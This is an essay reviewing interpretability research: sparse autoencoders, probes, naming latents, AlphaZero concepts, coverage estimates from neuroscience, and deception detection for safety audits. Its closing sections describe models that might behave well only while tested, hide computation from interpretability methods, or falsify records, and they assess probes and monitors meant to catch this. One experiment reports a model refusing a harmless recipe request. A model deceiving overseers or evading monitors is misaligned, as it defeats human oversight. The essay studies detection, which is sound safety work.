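If a researcher already knows which concept to look for, an ordinary probe usually does better than a sparse autoencoder. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) summarises two large comparisons from 2025. Kantamneni and colleagues assembled 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player, and trained one classifier on Gemma-2-9B's activations and another on the latents of an autoencoder. The latents gave no advantage, even when the training data were scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled. On AxBench, a benchmark of 500 concepts, four simpler methods detected concepts better than the autoencoder did. Asking the model to write about a concept also worked better than increasing the matching latent's activation. After these results, Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave sparse autoencoders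 a lower priority.

Peng and colleagues think the detection results are unsurprising. The latents come from the activations, so they can't contain information about a text that the activations lack, and they lose some information because reconstruction is imperfect.

They argue that these comparisons test the wrong use of autoencoders. In each one, someone chooses a concept, such as "basketball player", and then looks for it. An autoencoder is more useful for finding concepts that no one has specified in advance. In one of their examples, researchers wanted to know what makes people click on a news headline. They trained an autoencoder on numerical summaries of headlines, picked out the latents that predicted clicks, and had a language model describe them. The resulting hypotheses were more often statistically significant than those from other methods, and human raters found them more helpful.

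In another example, a language model wrote a rhyming couplet whose first line, about a carrot, ended with "grab it". Using a close relative of the sparse autoencoder, researchers found that a latent for "rabbit" was active before the model began the second line, which ended with "rabbit". Interventions supported the conclusion that the model had planned the rhyme. To find this with a probe, a researcher would have had to think of testing for "rabbit" at the end of the first line.

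The distinction seems right to me, but Peng and colleagues count a concept as unknown if the researcher couldn't have said beforehand that it was the answer, even though the concept itself may be familiar. Their example is "surprise" as a predictor of clicks. The latents they list from earlier studies have names such as "tax relief", "Byzantine Empire" and "a person named Katie or Kathryn". Finding these without a list saves a lot of guessing, but it doesn't show that the method can find a category people don't already have.

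They also point out that errors are easy to catch. Once a latent has a name, a researcher can label fresh data for that concept and check whether the labels predict clicks, without using the latent. This guards well against false discoveries, but it doesn't help find concepts that the autoencoder missed.

### What each design assumes

An autoencoder makes assumptions about geometry, even though it has no list of words. In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) identify these assumptions by determining which activations can switch on a given latent.

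With ReLU, a latent is on when a weighted sum of the activations exceeds some threshold, so the activations that switch it on all lie on one side of a flat boundary. In the example above, no flat boundary isolates cooking. Its direction lies between those of sport and law, so any boundary with strong cooking on the "on" side also has strong sport or strong law there.

TopK avoids this problem because it keeps only the K latents with the highest scores. Suppose K = 1 and the encoder multiplies the activations by each of the three directions. For (3, 4), the scores are 3 for sport, 4 for law and 5 for cooking, so only cooking stays on. For (5, 0), which is pure sport, the scores are 5, 0 and 3, so only sport stays on. This works at any strength because the highest-scoring latent depends only on the angle of the activations.

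But TopK keeps the same number of latents for every input, so a K that suits one concept will be wrong for another that needs more or fewer. For example, language models can represent the days of the week as points around a circle, which takes two dimensions, while other concepts need only one.

| Design | Assumption about concepts | Where it should struggle |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, and a variant called JumpReLU | A flat boundary separates each concept from the others | Concepts that only a curved boundary can separate, including some that differ in strength |
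| TopK | Concepts lie at different angles and all need the same number of dimensions | Mixtures of simple and many-sided concepts |

Hindupur and colleagues report that the same failures occur outside toy examples, even though directions have far more room in a layer with thousands of activations than in two dimensions. They tested the designs on artificial data, real activations and large natural datasets, and the autoencoders missed concepts that broke their assumptions. A new design called SpaDE, which allows for both problems, found some of the missed concepts. Hindupur and colleagues don't present SpaDE as a universal replacement, because they think the right design depends on how the network arranges its concepts, which is usually what the researcher is trying to find out.

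All of these designs treat a concept as a direction. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) contrasts this with methods that treat concepts as points. If the weekdays lie on a circle, a direction-based method can represent them with a group of latents that together span the plane containing the circle. A point-based method would place landmarks around the circle and describe each activation as a weighted average of a few of them. The landmarks follow the circle's shape, whereas the directions only identify the plane. A researcher inspecting the latents one at a time might never notice the circle.

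### Different runs, different latents

If an autoencoder recovers the features that a network uses, training it twice should produce the same features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by training autoencoders on the same data in the same order, changing only the random starting weights.

Latents have no fixed order, so latent 12 in one run might correspond to latent 9,000 in another. Paulo and Belrose used an algorithm to pair the latents of two runs one-to-one and maximize the average similarity of the pairs. They did this once with encoder weights and once with decoder weights, and counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

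Two training runs of an autoencoder with 32,768 latents, trained on one part of Pythia-160M, shared 42 per cent of their latents. Two runs of an autoencoder with about 131,000 latents, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared 30 per cent. Adding more runs increased the share of latents with a match, but only slowly. With nine runs on Pythia, about 35 per cent of a typical run's latents still had no match in any other run.

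Some of the unmatched latents were meaningful. In one run, a latent responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and a language model given that description could predict when the latent would be active, with a score of 0.865 out of 1. The latent it was paired with in the other run had a cosine similarity to it of only 0.10 and seemed to respond to stray characters inside words. Someone who had trained only the second autoencoder would probably never have found the first latent.

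Agreement between runs also depends on the autoencoder's design. Autoencoders with ReLU and a strength penalty agreed more than TopK ones, and earlier studies of small ReLU autoencoders had found over 90 per cent agreement. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder provides a useful way to divide up activation space rather than a list of the features the network truly uses.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, defend the idea that a true list of features exists. They assume that a network's representations are sparse sums of fixed directions, and prove that a well-trained autoencoder of limited size should recover the most common directions first. Larger autoencoders should recover more of them.

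Their intuition comes from inventing a small vocabulary. If someone whose window looks out on a tree beside a pavement coins a single word for the pair, they have to say "tree-with-pavement" and "no pavement" to describe a tree on its own. That takes as many words as having "tree" and "pavement" separately, so a good short vocabulary tends to keep the basic concepts.

They tested this on two embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers for search and comparison. About 70 per cent of the latents in autoencoders with roughly 4,000 latents had matches in autoencoders of all five larger sizes, up to about 131,000. Autoencoders trained on different kinds of text shared between 26 and 59 per cent of their latents. Principal component analysis, an older statistical method, mostly produced no shared components.

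I don't think these results contradict Paulo and Belrose much. A small autoencoder mostly learns common features, so the 70 per cent figure applies to the part of the list where both theories predict agreement. Paulo and Belrose also found that the most frequently active latents tended to appear in every run and the rarest in only one, though with many exceptions. The two studies also used different kinds of model. The stability of the common features is encouraging, but a category that nobody has thought of may well be rare, and so less likely to appear in every run.

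### Readable latents from random networks

Another test is to run the method on a network that has learned nothing, as researchers have done with probes. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on Pythia models of several sizes and on copies with random weights. For each autoencoder, a language model described 100 latents, then judged, using only the description, whether the words marked in a text were the ones that activated the latent.

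In the largest model, with 6.9 billion weights, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. They differed more in the smallest models. Scores fell to about chance only in a control that gave each occurrence of a word a new random set of input numbers, so the network couldn't identify repeated words.

The control suggests that latents can be readable because they track individual words. Random weights still preserve which word appeared, so an autoencoder can find a latent for that word, and "the word *serendipitous*" is an easy description to verify. Heap and colleagues measured how many different word pieces activated each latent. In the trained networks, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of word pieces, as one would expect if they were becoming more abstract, while latents in the random networks stayed tied to one or a few. The average readability score didn't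 reflect what the trained networks had learned.

Language may be especially prone to this problem, because rare words are sparse and meaningful before any network processes them. Heap and colleagues mention a study of chess in which autoencoders extracted far more structure from trained networks than from random ones. They suggest that useful chess concepts such as a fork aren't necessarily rare, so an autoencoder gets less help from sparseness in the input.

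Korznikov and colleagues tested autoencoders on data they had built from known directions. They made up 3,200 directions in a 100-dimensional space and added about 20 of them together to produce each data point. They also set the number of directions each autoencoder looked for, and the number it used at once, to the true values, which nobody knows for a real network.

| Design | Recovered, when all directions were equally common | Recovered, when some were much commoner than others |
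|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka | almost none | 7–9% |

In the second version, all four designs accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the data, which would normally look respectable, but they did so largely by finding the most common directions. The test is hard because 100 numbers have to encode so much information, but TopK's near-perfect score in the first version shows that the directions could be found.

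They then trained autoencoders on real language models while keeping some parts at or near their random starting values. They fixed the decoder's directions in one version and the encoder's weights in another. In a third, they kept each decoder direction at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its starting point. The restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 for readability, compared with 0.90 for normal ones. On detecting known concepts they scored 0.69 against 0.72, and on making targeted changes to the model's output 0.73 against 0.72.

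The third version is less random than it sounds. A cosine similarity of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by 37 degrees. That leaves plenty of room for learning in a space with thousands of dimensions, where random directions are nearly perpendicular. Korznikov and colleagues conclude only that a good result on the usual tests isn't enough to show that an autoencoder's latents are meaningful.

### How names bring the old categories back

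An autoencoder's output is a list of latents identified only by number, such as "latent 5,888", so somebody has to look at what activates each one and describe it. There are usually too many latents to do this by hand, so researchers give a language model some texts that activate a latent and some that don't, and ask what the first group has in common. A language model then uses the description to predict which new texts activate the latent, and researchers score the description by how well the predictions match the latent's actual activity.

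So although the search starts without labels, it still needs them at the end. A high score means that a short English phrase predicts when the latent is active. A low score could mean that the latent is meaningless, that it mixes several things, or that it tracks something consistent for which English has no short phrase. In Paulo and Belrose's 32,768-latent autoencoders, the average score was 0.72 and a quarter of the descriptions scored below 0.62. A researcher who keeps only the latents with high-scoring descriptions will discard any that track unfamiliar categories, along with the meaningless ones.

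Researchers can also miss an unfamiliar category by giving it a familiar name. If someone had named InceptionV1's high-low frequency detectors after seeing a few photographs of sharp objects against blurred backgrounds, they might well have chosen "object in focus", and that label would have been right most of the time.

Other researchers may start to treat a latent's description as its definition. AxBench takes its concepts from machine-written descriptions of latents, such as "references to JSON objects and their properties in programming contexts". The benchmark's examples are texts that do or don't fit the description. If a latent tracks something slightly different from its description, the difference counts as the autoencoder's error, even though the description may be wrong.

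### Discovery scored against a human list

The same difficulty affects tests of discovery. Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026), in *Retrieval is Enough*, ask whether autoencoders find anything that a researcher couldn't get by searching through stored examples. Their method, HARP, has no training stage. It stores 26 million lists of activations from about 3,900 documents, each with the text around the word that produced it. Given a new list of activations, a language model works as follows:

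1. Retrieve the stored activations most similar to the new ones, and read the texts they came from.
2. Guess a theme that the texts share, such as music.
3. Average the activations of the matching examples to get a direction for that theme.
4. Subtract whatever part of the new activations lies along that direction.
5. Search again with what is left, and look for the next theme.

The subtraction stops the search from returning the commonest theme again and again.

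Balasubramanian and Feizi tested HARP on summaries of US Congressional bills and short passages from Wikipedia. They averaged a model's activations over each passage and used each method to find the five main concepts. They report that HARP did better than a large public autoencoder and a language model trained to answer questions about activations, covering 1.6 to 1.9 times as much of what it should have found.

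This is some evidence against the view that autoencoders are best at discovery, but it doesn't refute it. In their main example, Peng, Movva and colleagues trained an autoencoder on the dataset being studied and used it to find one concept that predicts an outcome across many texts, whereas Balasubramanian and Feizi used a general-purpose autoencoder to summarise single passages. HARP also depends on its stored examples. It did poorly on the bills until Balasubramanian and Feizi added some legal documents, although adding documents is much easier than training a new autoencoder.

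The scoring matters more for unfamiliar categories. Balasubramanian and Feizi had a language model judge the five concepts twice, once against the passage and once against a list of concepts people had written for it. They note that the first comparison is more flexible, because annotators may leave things out. But both comparisons reward a method for saying what the passage is about.

A network's activations may contain other things, such as information about who probably wrote the text or whether the next sentence is likely to include a date. A method that found one of these would waste one of its five answers. Averaging over the whole passage also removes much of what the network computes at a single word. The test shows that HARP is good at recovering human topics from activations, which is useful, but a method's result on it is weak evidence of how well the method finds categories that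 people don't have.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Chess offers a way round this problem. AlphaZero plays better than any person, so it may well have concepts people lack, and strong players can show whether they have learned one by finding better moves. In a study first published in 2023, Schut and colleagues looked for such concepts in AlphaZero's activations and tried to teach them to people. *How Machine Learning Models Encode Knowledge* (Schut, 2025) presents this work as part of a general procedure: decide what a useful explanation requires, locate a concept in the network, verify that it influences the network's behaviour, and translate it into a form people can understand.

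Schut and colleagues wanted concepts that were both new and teachable, whereas McGrath and colleagues had probed AlphaZero for textbook ideas. Schut's team tried to teach the concepts to four grandmasters, who had each won a world championship title in classical, blitz or women's chess. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) report in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that the teaching succeeded, and conclude that the concepts were alien but learnable.

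This goes further than any result from autoencoders described so far, because the test didn't require anyone to name the concept. But four players is a small group, and world champions pick up new chess ideas unusually quickly. Hewitt and colleagues consider the choice of pupils sensible for this reason, since a concept has to be just beyond what the learner already knows.

Both requirements also limit what the search can find. To call a concept new, researchers need some record of what people already know, so human chess knowledge still shapes the result by determining what to exclude. Requiring concepts to be teachable removes any that people can't learn. If AlphaZero had 100 concepts that no human player has, and people could learn only ten of them, a study that kept only teachable concepts could teach all ten without revealing that the other 90 exist.

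That is reasonable if the aim is to improve human chess, since players can't use a concept they can't be taught. But it is a poor way to estimate how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could understand. People may still be unable to understand some of what AlphaGo, a related system, learned. In 2016, its 37th move in the second game against Lee Sedol surprised the best human players, and Hewitt and colleagues say that nobody has yet understood the general idea behind it.

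### The case for new words

Hewitt helped develop the structural probe, and Kim helped develop the method of concept directions. Both are well-known tools for template search. With Geirhos, they now argue that researchers should expect a network to have concepts that differ from human ones, and should give those concepts new names.

One of their reasons is confirmation bias. In 2017, OpenAI found a single neuron whose activity correlated fairly well with whether a review was positive or negative, and it became known as the sentiment neuron. Hewitt and colleagues don't think this is a bad name, but they would prefer to call the concept sentiment_m, with m for machine, as a reminder that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has worked out.

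Words also have a convenient level of detail. A full record of a network's calculations is exact but unmanageable, while a statement such as "AlphaZero will give up material for a better position" is too vague to predict much. Words that survive in a language tend to be specific enough to be informative and general enough to be worth reusing. They combine with other words, as "house" does in "courthouse" and "houseboat".

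Hewitt and colleagues consider several objections:

- **Larger models will come to share human concepts anyway.** They reply that a system with superhuman abilities is likely to move further from human concepts, because by definition people don't yet know how to do what it does.
- **Existing words are enough.** They accept that a long description in ordinary language may be possible for any concept, but say that it would be too clumsy to use, like having to define a house every time one mentions it.
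- **A complete map of the network would make new words unnecessary.** They point out that biologists have mapped every connection in the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans* and still can't explain how it works.

They concede a lot in their second reply. If ordinary language can describe any concept at length, we can in principle understand AI using our existing vocabulary, and new words are only a convenience. I think the argument from confirmation bias is stronger, because people tend to settle for the nearest familiar word even when a longer description is possible.

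To show that new words are practical, they added one to a language model, Google's Gemma. They created an embedding E_w for a new word w and left every other weight in the model unchanged. They then collected prompts x containing the new word, each with a preferred response y_c and a rejected one y_r, and adjusted E_w to minimise

the average of L(x, y_c, y_r),

where L is small when the model favours the preferred response. The word comes to mean whatever distinguishes the preferred responses from the rejected ones. A user who leaves it out of the prompt gets the original model.

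The first experiment taught Gemma a word for keeping to a requested length. In the examples, the new word replaced "ensure" in instructions such as "ensure that the response is between 600 and 1,000 words". Gemma never met the limits when the test prompts used "ensure", but met them much more often when they used the new word.

The second taught Gemma a new word for variety. Hewitt and colleagues asked it to guess a secret number from 1 to 9 and measured how likely it was to succeed within a given number of tries. Random guessing would succeed within ten tries 69 per cent of the time. Gemma nearly always said 5 or 7, so its chance was only about 20 per cent after 100 tries. With the new word, its guesses varied much more and its chance of success rose sharply.

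Both experiments show that people can control a model with an invented word, but the words stood for length and variety, concepts the researchers already understood. Only the third experiment passes a concept from the machine to people. Gemma scored its own answers out of 5, and the researchers trained a new word, good_m, to distinguish the highest-scoring answers from the lowest. When asked for an "extremely good_m" tiramisu recipe, the model wrote an effusive one. When asked for an "extremely not good_m" recipe, it refused to help, citing hazardous ingredients, although the training examples had never used "not" with the new word. On average, Gemma scored the first kind of answer 3.8 and the second 3.2.

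The combination with "not" is a nice result because it shows that the word can be used in ordinary sentences. It is less clear what anyone learned about Gemma's concept of quality. To find out what good_m means, the researchers had to read the answers and describe them in ordinary English, as effusive or as refusals. Hewitt and colleagues accept that having a word for a concept is not the same as understanding it.

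A later paper, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025), makes that last step easier to test. The researchers taught models new words for flattery, wrong answers and some of the more complex concepts in AxBench, then asked the models what the words meant. One model described the word for wrong answers as "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers". A model could easily invent such a description, so the researchers put the description into a prompt in place of the new word and checked whether it changed the answers in the same way. This test guards against descriptions that merely sound right, a common weakness of names for latents.

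Some of the descriptions included what the paper calls machine-only synonyms, which are ordinary words that seem to people unrelated to the concept but produce similar behaviour when they appear in a prompt. A description in plain English may therefore not mean the same thing to the model as to a person reading it.

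## How much the known categories leave unexplained

Finding a familiar category in a network doesn't show how much of the network it accounts for. Counting the parts that match no category, such as the many unlabelled units in Network Dissection, doesn't show how much those parts contribute to the network's computation. Neuroscientists had the same problem with the visual cortex, and two of them tried to calculate how much of it their standard categories left unexplained.

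### The other 85 per cent of the visual cortex

The primary visual cortex, or V1, is the first cortical area to process signals from the eyes. After 40 years of experiments, neuroscientists had a standard model of its neurons. In this model, a neuron takes a weighted sum of the brightness at each point in a small part of the image, squares the result if it is positive, and outputs zero if it is negative. The activity of neighbouring neurons then scales the response. Many V1 neurons have weights that make them respond most to a bar or edge at a particular angle.

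In 2005, Olshausen and Field estimated that as much as 85 per cent of what V1 does was still unaccounted for. Carandini, Demb and colleagues, in *Do We Know What the Early Visual System Does?* (2005), summarise the argument in a section by Olshausen himself. The slides for one of his talks contain the arithmetic. Olshausen, in *What is the other 85% of V1 doing?*, multiplies two numbers:

share understood = share of neurons studied adequately × share of their response variance explained

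He estimates the first at about 0.4 and the second at 0.3 to 0.4. Their product is 0.12 to 0.16, which leaves 84 to 88 per cent unexplained.

The first number accounts for neurons that experimenters tend to miss when they search the cortex with a single electrode. Olshausen estimates that they miss 5 to 10 per cent of V1 neurons because the electrical signals are small, another 5 to 10 per cent because the neurons don't seem to respond to images, and 50 to 60 per cent because the neurons are rarely active. If these groups don't overlap, they make up 60 to 80 per cent of V1 neurons, so he calls 40 per cent a generous estimate of the share that experimenters had sampled adequately.

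The estimate for rarely active neurons comes from the brain's energy budget, which suggests that neurons in the primate cortex fire less than once a second on average. Many experiments had reported much higher rates, even with no stimulus. Overlooking the neurons that rarely fire could explain the difference. In one of the distributions Olshausen plots, firing rates are exponentially distributed with an average of one spike per second, and 63 per cent of neurons fire less often than that. An experimenter who missed all of those neurons would measure an average of two spikes per second in the rest.

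The second number, the share of variance explained, is the same kind of score as the r² for chess concepts in AlphaZero. Olshausen's figure is for films that resemble what an animal normally sees.

Other figures in the same review would change the answer. In another section, Gallant reports that a standard model predicted about 20 per cent of the total variance in such an experiment. A later analysis found that a similar model predicted about 40 per cent of the *explainable* variance, which excludes the random differences in a neuron's responses to the same input, since no model could predict them. The unexplained share of V1 is 92 per cent if the second number is 20 per cent, and 84 per cent if it is 40 per cent.

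The calculation also counts every neuron outside the sample as completely unexplained. If the standard model worked equally well for those neurons, it would explain 30 to 40 per cent of V1's responses, leaving 60 to 70 per cent unexplained. The 85 per cent estimate is therefore best read as the share that nobody had yet shown they could explain.

### Biased neurons, images and theories

Besides the biased sample of neurons, Olshausen and Field identified biases in the choice of images and theories. Experimenters had mostly used spots, bars, gratings (regular stripes) and random noise. V1 neurons don't simply add up their inputs. If they did, their responses to these patterns would be enough to predict their responses to any image. As it is, a model that fits the responses to gratings may fail on an image of a forest. Experimenters can't test every image either, because a patch of only 8 ×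 8 points with 64 shades of grey has 2³⁸⁴ possible versions, which is more than 10¹⁰⁰.

The bias in theories came partly from pressure to tell a tidy story, which encouraged researchers to show where a theory fitted the data instead of looking for where it failed. One example is the division of V1 neurons into "simple" cells, which need light and dark in particular places, and "complex" cells, which tolerate changes in position. Olshausen asks whether these categories are real or a result of testing neurons with bars of light. He also doubts that the neurons detect edges, because filters like those in the standard model can't even find the outline of an object in a photograph.

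These biases can reinforce one another in any template search. A researcher who believes that neurons detect edges will test them with edges, keep the neurons that respond, and describe the responses in terms of edges.

Olshausen and Field named two further problems. One was that 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in a typical neuron's response in V1's main input layer depends on signals that don't come from the eyes, most of which come from elsewhere in the cortex. The other was that the standard model performed badly on natural scenes, sometimes predicting too weak a response and sometimes missing the response altogether.

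Carandini and colleagues collected figures showing that standard models explain less of the visual system's responses further from the eye. The models explained about 80 per cent of the variance in the retina's responses, though only to simple laboratory stimuli. They explained 35 to 40 per cent of the explainable variance in V1, and about 10 per cent in V4, a later visual area. The researchers disagree among themselves about how well they understand V1. They note that nobody had yet combined the known mechanisms, such as the way neurons adapt to recent input, into one model and tested it on complex films, so some of the unexplained variance might come from familiar mechanisms that the tested models left out.

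### What later recordings changed

Newer methods can record far more neurons at once, including those with weaker responses. In 2019, the Allen Institute, a brain research organisation, reported on nearly 60,000 neurons in the visual cortex of mice. Fewer than 10 per cent behaved as the textbook model predicts. About two thirds of the others responded reliably to something, but in more specialised ways than the model allows. The rest, about 30 per cent of all the neurons, were active but didn't respond reliably to any of the images or films.

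This supports the suspicion that earlier experimenters had studied an unusual minority, though the difference between species could explain part of the result. The result doesn't show what the last group does. Those neurons might respond to images the mice never saw, or they might do something other than vision.

Prediction has improved more clearly. *A simplified minimodel of visual cortical neurons* (2025) describes small neural networks that predict the responses of individual V1 neurons in mice and monkeys. The networks explained 71 per cent of the variance and did as well as much larger ones. This figure isn't directly comparable with Olshausen's, because such scores depend on the images, the timescale and whether the measure excludes noise.

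The small networks also suggest a change to the standard model. Their first layer contains a limited set of filters, much as the old model does, but their second layer combines these filters into a large number of more complicated functions. The familiar category seems to describe the first step but not all of what follows. The standard categories also don't cover the two-part receptive fields that Ding and colleagues found in mice.

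Putting 0.71 into Olshausen's formula in place of 0.3 to 0.4 would change the kind of understanding that the product measures. People could state the standard model in a few sentences, but a trained network can predict a neuron's response before anyone can describe what the neuron computes. When the variance explained rises, predictions may therefore have improved more than explanations.

### The remainder in a language model

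Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) set a similar standard for artificial networks in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They take understanding a network to mean knowing enough about its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal, such as controlling it.

They also give a reason to expect human categories to fall short of this standard. Language models learn by predicting the next piece of a text, and a model one hundredth the size of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, does this better than people. Some of what makes it better may have no name in linguistics. Sharkey and colleagues point out that even if a model wrote the same way as a person, researchers would still lack a mechanistic account of how people write. A complete match with human concepts would therefore not fully explain how the model writes.

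Sparse autoencoders have a remainder that is easy to calculate. If x is a list of activations, x̂ is the autoencoder's reconstruction and x̄ is the average over many inputs, the unexplained share is

Σ‖x − x̂‖² / Σ‖x − x̄‖²

The share of variance that an autoencoder leaves unexplained can be small even when the autoencoder has missed something essential. Suppose a layer has two activations that vary independently, the first with a variance of 99 and the second with a variance of 1, and the network's output depends only on the second. An autoencoder that reproduces the first perfectly and replaces the second with its average leaves only 1 per cent of the variance unexplained, but it loses everything that affects the output. If it instead reproduced the second and averaged the first, it would leave 99 per cent unexplained and the output would not change.

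Researchers can check for this by running the rest of the network on x̂ instead of x and measuring how much worse its predictions become. But they usually average the result over many texts, so a computation that matters in one text out of a million would barely change it. Safety teams are often looking for such rare behaviour.

Korznikov and colleagues also showed, in tests on artificial data, that an autoencoder can account for most of the variation without finding most of the directions that produced it. Barez and colleagues point out that an autoencoder may also rebuild a layer's activations by a different method from the one the network used to produce them.

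Researchers can study a network's computation on a particular prompt by building a graph. Its nodes are the active latents, and its links show how much each one contributed to others and to the output. Another measure of coverage is the share of prompts for which researchers consider the graph a satisfactory explanation. That share depends on which prompts they tried and how easily they are satisfied. A graph that explains one output well can still leave out a second route that the network uses to reach the same output on other prompts.

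### Percentages of different things

It is tempting to treat all these percentages as progress towards the same goal, but each would leave something out even if it reached 100 per cent:

| Measure | What 100 per cent would mean | What could still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons studied | Researchers have tested every neuron adequately | An accurate model of any of them |
| Explainable variance | A model predicts every response, apart from noise | An account of how the neuron produces it |
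| Autoencoder reconstruction | The latents rebuild the activations exactly | What the latents mean and how the network uses them |
| Latents with accurate descriptions | A short phrase predicts when each latent is active | Whatever is in the reconstruction error |
| Prompts explained | Researchers can account for every output they examined | Behaviour on other prompts |

Olshausen could multiply his two numbers because the second describes the neurons counted in the first. Most pairs of figures in the table can't be multiplied like this. If an autoencoder accounts for 80 per cent of the variation in one layer and researchers can explain half of the prompts they tried, it doesn't follow that they understand 40 per cent of the model, because the first figure concerns variation in activations and the second concerns a sample of behaviour.

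### What a failed search is worth

Coverage matters most when a search finds nothing. Suppose researchers look for a dangerous computation, such as one that produces deception. Let p be the probability, before the search, that the computation exists, c the probability that the researchers' categories cover it, and s the probability that the search detects it if they do.

If the computation exists, the search finds it with probability cs and misses it with probability 1 − cs. If it doesn't exist, we can assume for simplicity that the search always finds nothing. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the computation exists even though the search failed to find it:

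p(1 − cs) / (1 − pcs)

If p = 0.20, s = 0.90 and c = 0.30, then 200 of every 1,000 models contain the dangerous computation. The categories cover it in 60 of those, and the search detects it in 54. The search finds nothing in the other 946 models, but 146 of them, or about 15 per cent, are dangerous. If c is 0.90 instead, the search detects 162 of the 200 and finds nothing in 838 models. Of those, 38 are dangerous, so the share falls to about 5 per cent.

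All these inputs are illustrative. The next table keeps p at 0.20 and also shows the effect of a perfect detector:

| Coverage (c) | Probability after finding nothing, s = 0.90 | Probability after finding nothing, s = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 0.30 | 15.4% | 14.9% |
| 0.60 | 10.3% | 9.1% |
| 0.90 | 4.5% | 2.4% |

A better detector hardly helps when coverage is low. Raising s from 0.90 to 1 at c = 0.30 reduces the probability by only half a percentage point, because most of the danger lies outside the categories. Repeating the search with the same categories has the same limit. A second method that covers different things is more useful. If two methods each had c = 0.30 and s = 0.90, and their successes were independent, the probability after both found nothing would be about 12 per cent. Two methods that rely on the same human labels probably share many blind spots, so the real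 benefit would be smaller.

The value of c is usually unknown. Someone who considers 0.30 and 0.90 equally likely can use the average, 0.60, and conclude that a 10 per cent chance of danger remains. But they still need a reason to choose those two values.

None of the measures in the previous section gives c. An autoencoder that reconstructs 90 per cent of the variation in a model's activations doesn't necessarily have a 90 per cent chance of including the dangerous computation. The two numbers would be equal only if that computation were equally likely to be in any part of the variation. A dangerous computation that is rare, or unlike anything people have named, is more likely than most to be in the part the autoencoder misses. But a team that knows where to look could examine a small part of the network and still be likely to include the dangerous computation.

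### Stating coverage with every negative claim

Barez and colleagues recommend that researchers always state what share of the behaviours, features or computations they examined, and which tools they used. A team that had analysed 30 per cent of the computation, as in their deception example, should limit its claim to what it searched. It might report that there was no deception circuit among the connections with the top 10 per cent of attribution scores (estimates of how much each part contributes to the output).

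Their second example shows why even a clearly described search can mislead. After some safety training, a team picks the 1,000 latents that seem most relevant to malicious behaviour, finds that none contributes to deception, and concludes that the model has become safer. But the team chose the latents by their descriptions, so it would never have tested a latent that had a harmless-sounding description but could still contribute to deception. A bad description can therefore reduce coverage without anyone noticing.

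The advice is sensible but hard to follow in full. A team can count the latents or connections it examined, but to state what share of the model's computation they make up, it would also need to know how much computation there is and how to divide it. Barez and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty. Any explanation that people can follow leaves something out, and researchers can't easily estimate how much because they don't understand the full computation.

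Researchers can also miss circuits when they search an autoencoder or another simplified copy of the model instead of the model itself. The copy can give the same outputs as the original by a different method, so failing to find a circuit in the copy doesn't show that the original lacks it.

A value of c measured on today's models could also overestimate coverage in later ones. Barez and colleagues warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn to store information in forms that published methods can't read, for example by spreading a computation over many components. They therefore advise combining these searches with behavioural tests, attempts to provoke bad behaviour and, where possible, formal proofs.

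Researchers can estimate the product cs directly by hiding a known objective in a model and counting how often auditors find it. The estimate applies to objectives like the hidden one, which someone had to think of in advance.

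## Safety audits and behaviour nobody has named

Deception is the danger that safety researchers most often hope to detect by looking inside a model. A model that detects a test could behave well until it ends, so its answers during the test would look the same as an honest model's. Looking for deception in its activations is a template search, because people had the category long before neural networks. But a model may also go wrong in a way nobody has named, and researchers then need another way to find what has changed inside it.

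### Probes for deception

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, define strategic deception as systematically trying to give someone a false belief in order to bring about some outcome. A model that is mistaken doesn't meet this definition. The most common proposal for detecting strategic deception is a probe trained on transcripts labelled honest or deceptive. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested linear probes of this kind in 2025.

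How well such a probe works depends heavily on how many false alarms its users will accept. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested probes on records of AI agents, models that carry out multi-step tasks using software tools. Most of the deceptive examples involved falsification, and the probe for falsification had an AUROC of 0.979. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

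The probe raises an alarm when a score exceeds a threshold chosen by the user. When the threshold allowed false alarms on 2 per cent of neutral turns (a turn is one step in an exchange), the probe detected 56.8 per cent of the records containing falsification. At 1 per cent, it detected only 18.9 per cent. A company that checked 100,000 neutral turns a day would therefore reduce its false alarms from about 2,000 to 1,000 by using the stricter threshold, but would lose two thirds of its detections. The AUROC is high because most deceptive cases score higher than most harmless ones, but the threshold depends on the few harmless turns with the highest scores.

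The agents in these records were Gemini models, but the activations came from GLM-4.7-Flash as it processed the records. The probe therefore learned how GLM represents a written record of Gemini's behaviour, and had no access to Gemini's internal state. It may help an auditor, but using it is closer to reading the transcript than to detecting Gemini's intention to deceive.

Researchers also disagree about whether probes do better than monitors that read only a model's text. *Telling FIBS* (2026) calls the results of direct comparisons mixed, though probes matched or beat text monitors on several tasks. It also cites evidence that models represent different forms of deception differently. If so, a probe trained on one form may miss another.

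### What counts as an example of deception

Linguists mostly agree on which words in a sentence are nouns. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers don't yet have equally clear examples of strategic deception, because the label depends on what a model believes and what it is trying to achieve.

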